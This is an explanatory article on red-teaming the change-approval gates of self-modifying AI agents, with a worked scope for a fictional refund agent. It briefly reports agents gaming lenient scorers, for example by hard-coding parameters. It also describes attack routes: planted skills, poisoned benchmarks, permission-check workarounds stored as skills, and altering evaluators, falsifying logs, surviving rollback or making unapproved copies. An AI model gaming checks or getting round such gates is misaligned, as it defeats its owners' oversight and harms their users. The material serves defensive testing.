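# Red-team exercises on self-modifying AI systems: how to design them and what their results show

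## Self-modifying AI systems and how their changes are approved

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own prompts, tools, memory, code or weights. Its owner usually sets up a change-management system, made up of tests, approvals, records and undo procedures, that governs which changes take effect. The step that accepts or rejects a proposed change is called the gate. In a red-team exercise, testers attack this arrangement, with the owner's permission and under agreed rules, to find out whether a harmful change can get through.

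Most current self-modifying AI systems are agents built on a large language model. The model itself only produces text. Software around it, called the harness, gives it instructions, tools and a memory, and runs it in a loop until the task ends. The harness greatly affects what the model can do. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, cite a test of 50 mobile-app programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. An agent that rewrites its own harness can therefore become more capable, or more dangerous, without retraining.

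Prompts are the standing instructions that the model reads before it works. Tools are programs it can call, such as a file editor. Memory holds notes, lessons and reusable procedures from earlier tasks. Code here means the harness's own program, and weights are the numbers inside the model that are set by training. Some systems change their own weights, but the five described below change only their prompts, tools, memory or code.

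*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) includes among its criteria for self-evolution that the agent keeps an update and uses it in later work, which rules out an agent that corrects a draft and then forgets the correction. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) single out "recursive development", where a system changes the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit its future changes.

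Three coding agents modify themselves in different ways. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrites its own Python code and adds the new versions to an archive, from which later versions branch. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) introduces SICA, which edits its own full codebase. The version with the best mix of benchmark score, cost and speed writes the next one. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that does the rewriting in one editable program, so the rewriting procedure can change too.

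The bar for approval in these systems is low. The Darwin Gödel Machine admits a new version to its archive if the version compiles and can still edit code. Versions with poor benchmark scores are also admitted, though they are less likely to become parents. They are kept because they can lead to better versions. The best agent in the archive solved 50% of the benchmark's problems, against 20% for the starting agent, but twice in its lineage a version scored lower than its parent. A rule that excluded all such versions could have blocked that path.

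*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a gate as a trade-off between the risk of accepting a harmful update and the loss from rejecting a useful one. It cites a robotics experiment by Wei and colleagues in which an AI agent repeatedly revised the harness of a robot agent. Performance got worse within a few rounds when every revision took effect, but when a new version had to beat the current one first, success on held-out tasks (tasks kept from the system while it changes itself and used afterwards to test it) rose from 51% to 67%. A gate can also make the opposite error, a false rejection, in which it refuses a harmless and useful change. In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran admission decisions over fixed pools of candidate agents and found that stricter rules can reject useful versions.

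### One change through the Infinity Machine's gate

The Infinity Machine has a much stricter gate, with written numerical limits. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes it as a research agent for a single operator, who ran it in October 2026 on open problems in mathematics, quantum information and other fields.

Ganesan divides the system into a protected core, which the system cannot edit, and an editable part. The core holds the gate, the scorers, the hidden test data, the budget controls and the archive of versions. The editable part holds the prompts, tools, skills, a "playbook" of lessons and the procedure of the meta agent, which proposes edits. Anything that would let the agent change its own grade belongs in the core. SICA starts with an overseer, a second model that checks on the working agent every 30 seconds and can cancel a run, but Robeyns and colleagues let the system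 edit this overseer along with its tools.

Each edit by the Infinity Machine's meta agent comes with a manifest that lists the evidence, the supposed cause of the problem and the predicted fixes. The core later compares those predictions with the results, and a meta agent whose predictions keep failing gets fewer turns. Ganesan reports grading only one self-written change. It came to the same gate from a routine called consolidation, which read the records of 16 earlier runs and wrote four pieces of advice into the playbook. One was not to repeat searches that earlier notes had already tried. Another was to spend about 60 seconds on a pilot before committing a long budget to a narrow search.

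The gate first checks which files an edit changes. An edit may change at most 12 files, all in the editable part, and must leave every core file byte-for-byte identical. An edit that fails this check is not tested.

Next the core runs the candidate and compares it with the current version on two groups of small programming tasks. The held-in group consists of a parser for tables stored as text, a route-planning problem and a graph-colouring problem. The held-out group consists of merging intervals and packing bins. Scores run from 0 to 1, and neither group's score may fall by more than 0.03. The candidate may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the current version.

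A change that raises the score by more than 0.3 does not take effect automatically either; the core holds it for a human to review. Such a large gain may come from a broken scorer rather than a better agent, and Ganesan had seen agents exploit lenient scorers four times in the machine's research work. In one case, an agent "reduced" a tiny model from five parameters to one by writing the other four into the program as constants.

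The playbook change scored 0.944 on the held-in tasks against 0.927 for the current version, and both scored 1.000 on the held-out tasks. The gate rejected the change because it cost $5.50 to run, 2.02 times the current version's $2.72.

This evidence about the gate is thin because it rests on one change and one run of each task, and Ganesan notes that the gain was within noise. Whether the gate made a false rejection depends on how much a gain of 0.017 is worth to the owner. The limits on lost score and on suspicious gains had not yet determined the outcome of any case, and every discovery Ganesan reports came from the system's original version.

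The rules also leave gaps that more runs would not close. If the held-in score is a plain average, one of the three tasks could fall by 0.09 while the others stayed the same, and the change would pass. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends a task-by-task check for this reason. The core protects the scorers from tampering but not from accidental errors. In one of the machine's unattended runs, an agent wrote a task's scoring range in reverse, so a record-breaking answer would have scored worse than the starting answer, and none of the automatic checks caught the error.

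The archive stores the whole family tree of versions, so a rollback, which restores an earlier version, can reverse any change the gate has accepted. A rollback restores only the state of the computer, so it cannot unsend an e-mail that the agent sent in the meantime.

### The Self-Healing Harness and its 211 damaging fixes

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes behavioural rules in plain language and can look them up while it works. When scores within a session stall or drop, the harness notifies the agent, which inspects the record of what went wrong and writes a rule meant to prevent a repeat. The rule applies at once on a trial basis so that its effect can be measured. It carries over to later sessions only if a gate promotes it after testing it against the agent's past sessions. The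 agent cannot alter the evaluator, the gate, the stored sessions or the record of promotions.

To decide, the gate replays up to three sessions that contain the failure and up to two protected cases, which are stored sessions with some behaviour that had worked. It scores each replay on several measures, among them task completion and correct use of tools. Let Δ be the new score minus the old one. The gate promotes a rule if

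- Δ ≥ 0.05 on the target measure in at least one failure case, and
- Δ > −0.05 on every measure in every replayed case.

A single loss of 0.05 or more disqualifies the rule, however much it improves its target. The Infinity Machine requires less improvement, with a minimum gain of zero, so a change that improves nothing can pass.

Over 16 runs, covering four models and three families of benchmarks, the agents proposed 2,306 rules and the gate promoted 1,244 of them. The gate rejected 383 rules because of their replay results. Of these, 172 had failed to improve performance on the failure that prompted them. The other 211, or 55%, had improved it but damaged something that worked before, and one of them cut a task-completion score by 0.60. A gate that measured only the target failure would have accepted all 211. Another 420 rules were promoted on their replay results, so these damaging fixes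 made up about a quarter of the 803 rules decided by replay.

Other self-modifying agents show the same pattern. Wang and colleagues compared sixteen evolved agents with their starting versions and found that each could solve some new tasks but could no longer solve some old ones. One agent's average success rate rose by 5.2 points even though it failed ten tasks that its starting version had solved.

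The figure of 211 could be too low, because two protected cases per round, chosen without regard to the rule's subject, will miss side effects elsewhere. It could also be too high, because agents vary from run to run and some losses close to 0.05 may be chance. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeating a replay gives the same verdict, and they did not run a comparison in which every rule takes effect without a gate. Their result therefore establishes that agents often propose damaging fixes, but not how much better off an agent is with the gate than without it.

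When replay was impossible, the gate used a weaker trial that checked the next three sessions for the original failure and included no protected cases. It used this trial for every decision on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and rejected no changes.

Tayebati and colleagues address only accidents. They assume that the agent is not an adversary and offer no defence against one that manipulates the evaluator or writes a rule whose harm the measures cannot detect.

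### Red teams and regression tests

A red team does not make that assumption. It is a group of people or AI agents who attack a system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's attack in order to improve the organisation's defences. Its entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* is broader and covers any structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in collaboration with its developers.

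The team begins with a threat model, which states who the adversary is, what they want, and what they know and can do. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples of questions to settle, such as whether the attacker can only send the agent messages or can also tamper with its tools' output or write to its memory. If changes must pass an approval gate, the threat model also has to cover who can propose a change and who can influence the evidence for it. Some teams then work through an attack set, a fixed list of attacks chosen before the test.

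A test in which no attack succeeds is easy to overrate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that failing to find risks does not mean the risks are low, since red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

A regression test reruns known cases after a change to check that what used to work still works. The protected cases of the Self-Healing Harness are regression tests, and the five small tasks of the Infinity Machine serve the same purpose. Nobody involved is trying to get past these tests, whereas a red team looks for cases they don't cover.

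Suppose an edit to the Infinity Machine's prompts did not affect its performance on those five tasks but made the agent skip a permission check in some other kind of work. The edit would change one file without raising costs or lowering the score, so the gate would accept it under its published limits. The regression tests would have worked as designed and still missed the skipped check.

The two methods do contribute to each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises developers to turn every attack a red team discovers into an automated regression test that each new release must pass. The test guards against the return of that attack but doesn't search for new ones. The same becomes largely true of an attack set that a team reruns unchanged for long enough.

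### A target that changes

An accepted change to a self-modifying system persists, whereas a successful attack in a test of a fixed chatbot produces a bad answer that doesn't carry over to the next conversation. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One gives an unsafe response and retains nothing. The other stores the workaround as a reusable skill, receives a high score for the task, and applies the skill in later work, long after the input that led to it is gone. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) places the first chance to intervene at admission, when a change is being considered for storage, and notes that an instruction can be relevant to the current task but unsafe to store for reuse.

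An accepted change can also influence later changes. Zhang and colleagues measured this with beneficial changes in the Hyperagents experiments. They took agents that had already improved themselves at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and transferred different parts of them to the new task of grading olympiad mathematics solutions. Each combination then produced new versions for 50 rounds. Transferring only the part that solves tasks gave a median gain of 0.10 in test score, while transferring only the part that writes the modifications gave 0.62, almost the same as transferring both. A harmful edit to the modifying part could presumably transfer just as well, and the attacks on self-rewriting coding agents in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) rely on this kind of inheritance.

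Red-team results may not hold for later versions of a system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that an agent that passes a red-team evaluation may fail it after a model upgrade. Developers know when they install an upgrade, but a self-modifying system can produce new versions continually. The Darwin Gödel Machine generated 80 in a run of about two weeks, or nearly six a day. A red team that needed a week to attack one version of such a system would finish about 40 versions behind. Changes that are harmless individually may also do harm in combination.

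Gertler and colleagues conclude that the model's name no longer identifies the system under evaluation. They propose recording which parts may change, the configuration at the start and end of a run, and each material change with its author and authorisation. They would store the record where the agent cannot write to it, because an agent that can switch off an approval could also leave that change out of the record.

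## Choosing the claim, the adversary and what the red team may attempt

"The gate is secure" is too vague to test, because nobody has said what would prove it wrong. A testable claim names the version, the harmful outcome, the adversary, the budget and the period. Suppose a fictional delivery company, Tern Parcels, runs an agent that handles complaints and can pay refunds of up to €50, while larger refunds need approval from a member of staff. The agent rewrites its own prompts, tools and memory, and a gate decides which of those changes to keep. Tern might claim:

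> Four testers will try to get changes past gate 3.1 between 11 and 29 January 2027. They know how the gate works, control the agent's parcel-tracking tool and have €40,000 to spend. They will not get a change past the gate, even on a trial basis, that makes the agent pay more than €50 without staff approval.

One such payment would show that the claim is false.

### Turning the claim into a test

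The version number identifies the gate and the rest of the protected core, which Tern freezes for the three-week test. The agent keeps changing as it would in normal use, so Tern records the agent's starting version and each change the gate accepts.

Readers can't tell from a version number which changes go through the gate. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Lin, Deng and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent framework built around self-modification. Its security scanner blocked only one of the 40 on the path the agent uses to store its own changes. Tern should therefore list every route by which a change can become permanent and say whether the claim covers each one.

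Testers have to be able to observe the harmful outcome. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) advise organisations to state at the start of a project what they want the system to do and what they cannot allow it to do. *GreyZone* (2026), an evaluation of red-teaming services on agent applications, counts an attack on a banking assistant as successful only if a transaction goes through. In a case with a coding agent, diagnostic messages helped the attacking service refine its request, but the attack did not succeed because the agent never revealed the protected credential.

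An attacker might talk Tern's agent into one large refund without changing the agent. That would be a serious flaw, but it wouldn't show that the gate had accepted a change. To test the gate, the testers need to produce the payment in a fresh session, with the tracking tool back to normal and no message from them, and to show that the agent's starting version doesn't pay in the same situation.

The claim includes the words "even on trial" because some systems, such as the Self-Healing Harness, let a change take effect before the gate has decided on it. A harmful rule could run for several sessions in such a system without ever being promoted. A claim about promoted rules alone would still be true, even though a harmful rule had been in force.

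Tern writes the pass rule before the test, because afterwards both sides have reasons to interpret it in their own favour. Suppose the testers get a change accepted that makes the agent pay €40 twice for one lost parcel. Tern's staff will want to point out that no single payment exceeded €50, and the testers will want to count the total of €80. Either reading could be reasonable, so Tern has to choose one before the test.

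The Infinity Machine has a pass rule of this kind for new scorers. In its autonomous mode, as Ganesan describes it, one agent writes the scorer for a research problem and another tries to construct invalid answers that the scorer will accept. The core then runs all of these answers through the scorer. If the scorer accepts even one, the audit fails and the first agent has to repair the scorer, with a limit of three rounds.

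A gate that refused every change would pass a test that counted only successful attacks. Tern's rule therefore requires the gate to accept at least eight of ten harmless, useful changes mixed in with the attacks. The rule also specifies when the result is neither a pass nor a fail, for example if Tern patches the gate halfway through the test.

### Outsiders, tools, insiders and the agent itself

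Lin and colleagues sort adversaries by the channel they control: the user interface, outside data, the evaluation signal, the supply chain or other agents. Some channels are much harder to reach than others. Anybody can write to a public agent, but few people can tamper with its software before installation. Self-modification narrows this gap, because a customer whose message ends up in a stored change can gain the kind of lasting influence that otherwise requires access to the supply chain. Tern would therefore be wrong to rule out its customers as adversaries just because they have so little access.

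Some outsiders only supply data or benchmarks. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno give their attacker full control of a benchmark, including its scoring, that a coding agent uses to evaluate itself, but no access to the agent, its harness or its model. The attacker could publish the benchmark and wait for someone to use it. The attacker wants later versions of the agent to write a particular security flaw into ordinary code at "non-trivial rates". That goal is precise enough for finding out whether an attack is possible, but a rule for passing the exercise would need a specific rate.

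The outsider in *EVOMAL* (2026) has even less access. This attacker can publish skills, which are reusable procedures for agents, but cannot see the model, the running agent or the victim's tasks. The attack works by getting the agent to read a planted skill and then write a harmful one of its own, so the agent doesn't have to run the planted skill. Screening what outsiders submit won't catch a skill that the agent wrote, so the defender has to control what the agent reads and stores.

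A compromised tool is harder to classify because it can do two kinds of damage. It can return false information to the agent, and if it runs as code on the owner's machines, it may also be able to act with the agent's permissions. Tern needs to decide which of these it is testing and check whether the gate uses the same tool to test changes. If the tracking tool falsely reports a parcel as lost and the gate's tests rely on that report, the adversary controls part of the evidence used to judge a change as well as part of the agent's work.

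The third adversary is an insider who can approve changes. According to Majumdar and colleagues, most AI experts fail to consider insider risks. A protected core keeps the agent out, but somebody has to maintain it. The operator of the Infinity Machine fixed bugs in the core and three times wrote new search strategies by hand, which Ganesan counts as changes to the core under the machine's own rules. A single operator has nobody else to check such changes. If one approver at Tern can accept anything alone, the result of a test is already known. Testing is useful only once something limits the insider, such as a second approval or a log that approvers cannot edit. Yang (2026), in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity*, proposes running the permission rules, the evaluator and the audit log under a separate administrative identity, and on a separate host where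 the risk is high. Yang has not reported an implementation.

Finally, the agent itself may be the adversary. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) note in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that this differs greatly from ordinary security work, where the software is the target, and suggest insider threats as the nearest parallel. Yang treats the learning agent as an untrusted proposer that can request changes but cannot alter the policy, the evaluator, the audit log or the shutdown mechanism. Testers can play this adversary by submitting changes with the same rights as the agent.

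Tayebati and colleagues leave this adversary out. They assume a non-adversarial agent, so the gate doesn't have to stop an agent that works around the rule store or keeps a behaviour going through another channel. Their evidence supports a claim such as "when an agent that isn't trying to get past the gate proposes a rule, and replay is possible, the gate rejects the rule if it lowers a measured score by 0.05 or more in a replayed case". This property is useful, but much narrower than keeping harmful rules out.

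Assuming that the agent is not adversarial also excludes much of what an outsider could do through it. An honest agent that has read a planted skill may write the same harmful rule as a dishonest agent, and the gate would have the same evidence in both cases. The assumption is reasonable for a study of accidents, and Tayebati and colleagues state it openly, but anyone who quotes their result should quote the assumption with it.

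### What the red team tries to achieve

The red team needs goals that let it choose its own methods. Instructions for human red-teamers typically state an objective, according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), and some also suggest topics and strategies or list things not to do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists instructions among the factors that can significantly change a red team's results, so testers should publish their instructions with their findings.

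For a change-management system, six goals cover most of what an owner has to fear:

- **Get a harmful change accepted.** The gate approves the change, and the forbidden behaviour appears in later sessions.
- **Alter the evaluator.** The scorers, hidden tests or thresholds no longer match the frozen copy.
- **Widen permissions.** The agent or one of its tools gains an ability that the owner had not granted, whether or not it uses it.
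- **Falsify the record.** The log omits a change, or names the wrong author or approver.
- **Survive rollback.** The behaviour continues after the owner restores an earlier version.
- **Create an unapproved copy.** A version of the agent runs, or is ready to run, outside the owner's register.

An altered evaluator is usually worse than one bad acceptance because it affects every later decision. An evaluator can also go wrong without anyone tampering with its files. Gong and colleagues point out that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, its blind spots may get worse each round. They also warn that removing the original source of a problem may not remove its later effects. A rollback test therefore has to check both the harmful change and anything the agent built from it, such as a skill based on a false memory.

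To catch a falsified record, the testers need a second record to compare it with. The core of the Infinity Machine keeps its own log of tool calls and never relies on an agent's report of what it ran. Without a log like this, the testers could tell that two accounts differed but not which one was right.

The owner and the testers should also agree on which goals matter most. *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise about a swarm of surveillance drones in which the defending and attacking teams listed the same four losses but ranked them differently. The defenders put loss of life first and loss of sensitive information last, while the attackers put loss of sensitive information first. The attackers then devised 21 attacks, 11 of which the defenders had not anticipated. A list of permitted attacks drawn up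 by the defenders beforehand would have left out those 11.

### Access, attempts, time and money

Testers usually describe access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but these terms are too imprecise for a claim. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), black-box access means sending inputs and analysing outputs, grey-box access gives some view of the model's internals, and white-box access includes its weights, activations and architecture. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has logs, prompts and records of tool calls but none of the model's internals. Readers can't tell from the term "grey-box access" alone whether testers saw any of the internals, so testers should list the items they received.

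The model's weights are rarely the most useful thing to give people testing a gate. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for things like source code, training data and internal evaluation results, and it would cover the gate's code and thresholds. An owner has three main options: to show the testers only the gate's decisions, to show them the scores as well, or to give them access to the gate's internals.

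Showing testers only the gate's decisions puts them roughly in an outsider's position and is easy to arrange. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model, and that grey-box access with more information might be enough for a release with a significant jump in capability. The same reasoning applies to gates, so an owner who is about to give an agent much more freedom should not rely on testers who know almost nothing about the gate.

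Limited access can still produce useful findings. The attackers in the drone exercise had only black-box knowledge, and Walsh and colleagues count ten of their 21 attacks as at least partly successful. However, the attacks were judged in a planning exercise, and for one that used printed patterns to hide people from the cameras, the conclusion was that only a practical test could show whether it would work. No second team attacked with fuller access, so the exercise doesn't show how much the first team missed.

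Seeing scores helps testers improve an attack. If a rejected change lost 0.04 on one measure and nothing on the others, they know what to revise. Showing testers the scores suits an exercise in which the adversary would also see them. In the Infinity Machine's research work, agents see a public score but never the private one, so testers playing those agents should get only the public score.

Full access to the internals saves testers time and lets them find design flaws they might otherwise find only by luck. It also matches the access that several real adversaries have, including an insider, someone with a leaked copy of the code, and an agent that has read the code of its own gate. But the owner has to trust the testers with all of the internals, and a successful attack may depend on knowledge that many attackers would not have.

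The number of attempts can matter as much as access. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 10% of the time, and 100 attempts about 63%. Real attackers also learn from their failures. In one of the *GreyZone* cases, an agent rejected the first request but complied after the attacking service claimed authorisation, so a test limited to one attempt would have recorded a refusal. A low limit makes sense if the owner actually locks people out after a few rejected changes. If the adversary is the agent itself, the limit should be at least as high as the number of changes it makes in normal use.

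The red team's time and expertise should also match the adversary's. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for specifications that set the team's size, skills, time and initial access for each type of attacker. To imitate the most capable tier, OC5, it would give the red team insider credentials, physical access to facilities, white-box knowledge of the system and the network access that an unknown software flaw would provide. Providing this access makes up for a shortage of time. A red team with three weeks can be given a password at the start that a hostile state could spend a year obtaining.

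AI agents can make far more attempts than human attackers for the same money. Each fully autonomous run of the Infinity Machine cost less than $10 in model usage, including usage by the agent that attacks the new scorer. At that price, €40,000 would pay for thousands of attempts. A budget therefore needs to limit the number of attempts as well as the spending.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The case for generous access goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military communication in the 19th century. His principle is that a cryptographic system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The closest thing a gate has to a key is the content of its hidden tests, which the owner can replace more easily than the whole design if they leak. It therefore makes sense to give the red team the gate's design (its code, its thresholds and the kinds of test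 it runs) and withhold the hidden tests, unless the adversary in the claim would have those as well.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) concedes that secrecy helps, because attackers who must first figure out how a system works may find fewer of its flaws. The argument against relying on secrecy is that it gives the owner a false sense of security.

A defence can become less effective when the attacker knows how it works, as an example from hardware security shows. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) describes attackers who train models to extract information from a shared chip's power use. The defence distorts the data by a fixed, public rule. At its strongest setting, it held one of the attackers' models to 45.5% accuracy when that model was trained on undistorted data. When the attacker applied the same rule to the training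 data, accuracy rose to 56.5%, and the other four types of model also recovered some accuracy. The researchers therefore do not claim that the defence is secure against an attacker who adapts.

Some evidence also favours secrecy. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) examines attackers who prepare misleading images on their own image classifier and then use them against someone else's. These attackers can benefit from using a defended classifier if the target is defended and an undefended one if it is not, so merely revealing that a defence exists can help them. The finding covers one kind of attack on image classifiers, and it bears on what an owner should publish. Tern can keep its gate's design confidential in daily use and still give it to the red team.

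Giving testers the gate's code and design lets the exercise test the defence rather than its secrecy. When testers without the code fail, nobody can tell whether the gate stopped them or they ran out of time working out how it functions. An owner might object that no real attacker would have so much access. That may be true, and it means a successful attack shows less, because an outsider without the code might never have found it. But the design may not stay secret, since staff leave and code leaks.

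Testers given generous access have to list everything the owner granted, or readers will mistake an attack that needed the source code for one that any customer could carry out. They can also repeat each successful attack with less access, first without the source code and then without the scores, to find out which adversaries could have managed it. Roesner and Kohno gave themselves more power than their stated attacker in one experiment, and they say so prominently.

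### Rules of engagement

NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* entry defines these rules as detailed guidelines and constraints for a security test. The parties agree them before the test starts, and they authorise the testers to carry out defined activities without asking again. AI red-teaming researchers have given them little attention. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers about AI red teams, none of which reported a preparatory stage, when the parties would normally agree the rules.

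Everyone whose systems the test will touch should give written permission. Tern can authorise an attack on its own gate, but not on the company that hosts its model. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading model providers often don't protect security researchers who act in good faith, so the testers may be unprotected if only Tern has given permission.

The rules then list the forbidden targets, which for Tern include real customers' data, the live payment network and the private accounts of staff. The testers work on a copy of the system, but it can still have working connections to outside systems.

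Stop conditions are events that require the testers to halt without waiting for a meeting. The obvious ones are an effect outside the test system and contact with real personal data. A gap in the log should also stop the test, because nobody could interpret the later results. Yang builds a similar rule into the agent's own controls, which block it from proceeding when the audit record is incomplete. Before the first attack, somebody should also check that backups exist and can be restored. The European Central Bank (ECB, 2025) requires this check in TIBER-EU, its framework for red-team tests of financial firms' live systems.

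A referee should settle disputes, because the owner hopes the system will pass and the testers hope their attacks will succeed. In TIBER-EU, the referee is the test manager, who works for a public authority and is independent of the firm. The test manager can refuse to recognise a test if, for example, one side acts in bad faith or the test loses its secrecy. The firm may still continue the exercise to learn from it, but it gets no certificate. If the firm and the test manager cannot agree on a departure from the scope, both can escalate to their superiors.

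A small control team inside the firm manages the test. ECB guidance makes this team responsible for keeping any effect on the business within the firm's accepted level of risk. Its members are the only people at the firm who know about the test. This secrecy matters for any gate that includes human approvers, because an approver who expects an attack will probably read each change more carefully than usual.

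Someone should be responsible for keeping successful attacks secure, because a working attack is dangerous until the system's owner has fixed the flaw. A self-modifying agent that learns from the records of earlier runs, as the Infinity Machine does, could also learn from a successful attack left among them. The testers should therefore store their attacks where neither the agent nor its later versions can read them, and the rules should state who has access and when the copies will be deleted.

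Disclosure is the last item to settle in advance. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the host allow publication after a grace period, and that the parties agree on who will inform others affected by a flaw. They cite a method for extracting a model's training data, which its discoverers reported to OpenAI. OpenAI patched the weakness, but Google later released models that had it too. If Tern built its agent on a public framework, a flaw in the framework's gate would affect every other company using that framework.

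*Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* adds that the rules should state which decision the test is meant to inform. A company deciding whether to widen an agent's powers may need a stricter pass rule than one looking for bugs to fix.

### A one-page scope for Tern's gate

The terms below would fit on one page. A campaign is one complete run, from a fresh start, by an attacker who adapts after each failure.

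| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the agent may go on changing its own tools after January 2027. |
| Claim | The red team will not get a change past gate 3.1, even on trial, that makes the agent pay more than €50 without staff approval. |
| System | A copy of the live system with dummy bank accounts. Tern freezes the gate and the rest of the protected core. The agent starts at version 118 and may change its prompts, tools and memory. |
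| Adversary | An outsider who controls the parcel-tracking tool's output and can write to the agent as a customer. |
| Not covered | Approvers who misuse their rights, an agent that works against Tern of its own accord, and changes to the underlying model. |
| Other goals | Altering the evaluator, widening other permissions, falsifying the log, surviving rollback and creating an unapproved copy. The testers report these separately. |
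| Access | The gate's code and thresholds, and the scores of every change the agent proposes. No hidden tests and no staff passwords. |
| Budget | Four testers, 11 to 29 January 2027, €40,000 including model usage, and 30 campaigns of up to 20 attempts each. |
| Fail | One payment above €50 without approval, in a fresh session with normal tool output and no message from the testers, where version 118 does not pay. Two smaller payments do not count, but the testers report them. |
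| Pass | The testers complete all 30 campaigns without such a payment, the protected core stays intact, and the gate accepts at least eight of ten useful changes that the referee submits. |
| No result | Any other outcome, including a patch to the gate during the test. |
| Permission | Signed by Tern, the model provider, the hosting company and the supplier of the tracking tool. |
| Forbidden | Real customer data, the live payment network, private accounts, and threats or bribes to staff. |
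| Stop at once | Any effect outside the copy, any real personal data, or a gap in the log. |
| Referee | An outside security engineer whose fee does not depend on the result. Tern's approvers do not know the dates of the test. |
| Custody | The referee keeps successful attacks in encrypted storage that the agent cannot reach, and deletes them a year after the fix. |
| Disclosure | Tern hears of a success within 24 hours and warns other users of the framework if they are affected. The testers may publish after 90 days. |

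## Simulated, replica and live tests

Tern's testers will attack a copy of its live system, which is one of six possible settings for a red-team exercise. The table lists the settings roughly from safest to most realistic.

| Setting | What it can show | What it misses | What it could damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Replay:** the agent works through recorded cases again with a proposed change in force | Whether the change harms behaviour that the records cover | Situations that have never come up before | Very little, if the records stay private |
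| **Sandbox:** an isolated computing environment with invented customers and parcels | Whether an attack can work in principle | Tern's actual settings, staff and connected systems | Outside systems, if the agent gets out |
| **Full replica:** a copy of the live system with dummy bank accounts | Faults in Tern's own code and settings | Real customers, busy staff and anything that changed after the copying | Outside systems, and any real data or passwords left in the copy |
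| **Shadow running:** the agent proposes changes in response to live inputs, but none takes effect | Which changes real complaints lead to, and the gate's verdict on each | What an accepted change would do next | Customers' privacy, and the live system if someone applies a change by mistake |
| **Limited live test with rollback:** accepted changes take effect for a few accounts and a short time | Whether a change gets past the real gate and works with the real payment system | Rare cases and slow effects | The accounts in the test, and later versions that inherit the change |
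| **Full live test:** the testers attack the system that all customers use | How the whole defence copes, including the staff | Attacks that the rules forbid | Any customer's money or data, and every later version |

Replay takes few resources, and some gates already depend on it. The Self-Healing Harness of Tayebati and colleagues tests each new rule on a few past sessions. It also reruns all its stored cases with every current rule in force, because rules that each passed alone can do damage together. A red team can also replay old attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used regression tests to check that jailbreaks (messages that get a model to ignore its safety rules) from earlier testing no longer worked, and then ran new rounds of automated attacks.

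In a sandbox, testers can try new attacks hundreds of times and reset everything in between, but they have to invent everything the sandbox contains. If Tern's payment provider automatically retries failed transfers, a flaw that depends on those retries won't appear unless the testers thought to simulate them.

A full replica copies such details. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using several AI models to look for faulty settings in a staging copy of its research platform, where it tests software before release. The search found several real issues that the same search in an invented network could not have found, and AISI fixed them.

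Copying a self-modifying agent is harder than copying a network because the agent's memory affects how it behaves. Version 118 of Tern's agent has learned from thousands of complaints, and some of its notes probably contain customers' names and addresses. Tern's rules require the test to stop if real personal data turns up, so somebody has to remove that data from the memory first. The cleaned agent may behave differently from the original. Tern can get an idea of the difference by giving both agents the same ordinary complaints before the attacks begin.

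For shadow running, Tern would send a copy of each incoming complaint to a second agent, whose replies nobody would receive. The gate would accept or reject this agent's proposed changes, but none would take effect. The testers must add their attacks only to the copied complaints, because the live agent would also read anything sent to Tern's public complaints address and might learn from it. Shadow running is good for finding false rejections, since staff can review the changes the gate rejected. But every proposal comes from the same starting version, so shadow running can't show how one accepted change leads to the next.

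Some systems already run small live trials during normal operation. The Self-Healing Harness, for example, runs a three-session trial when it can't replay a case. If it has no history to compare those sessions with, it assumes that the original failure used to happen in every session, so a single session without the failure is enough for promotion. Three sessions of live use can therefore be weaker evidence than a careful replay.

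### How a simulation can mislead

A simulation can make attacks look easier or harder than they are. AISI's hardest simulated network is a useful example because AISI published the test conditions in detail.

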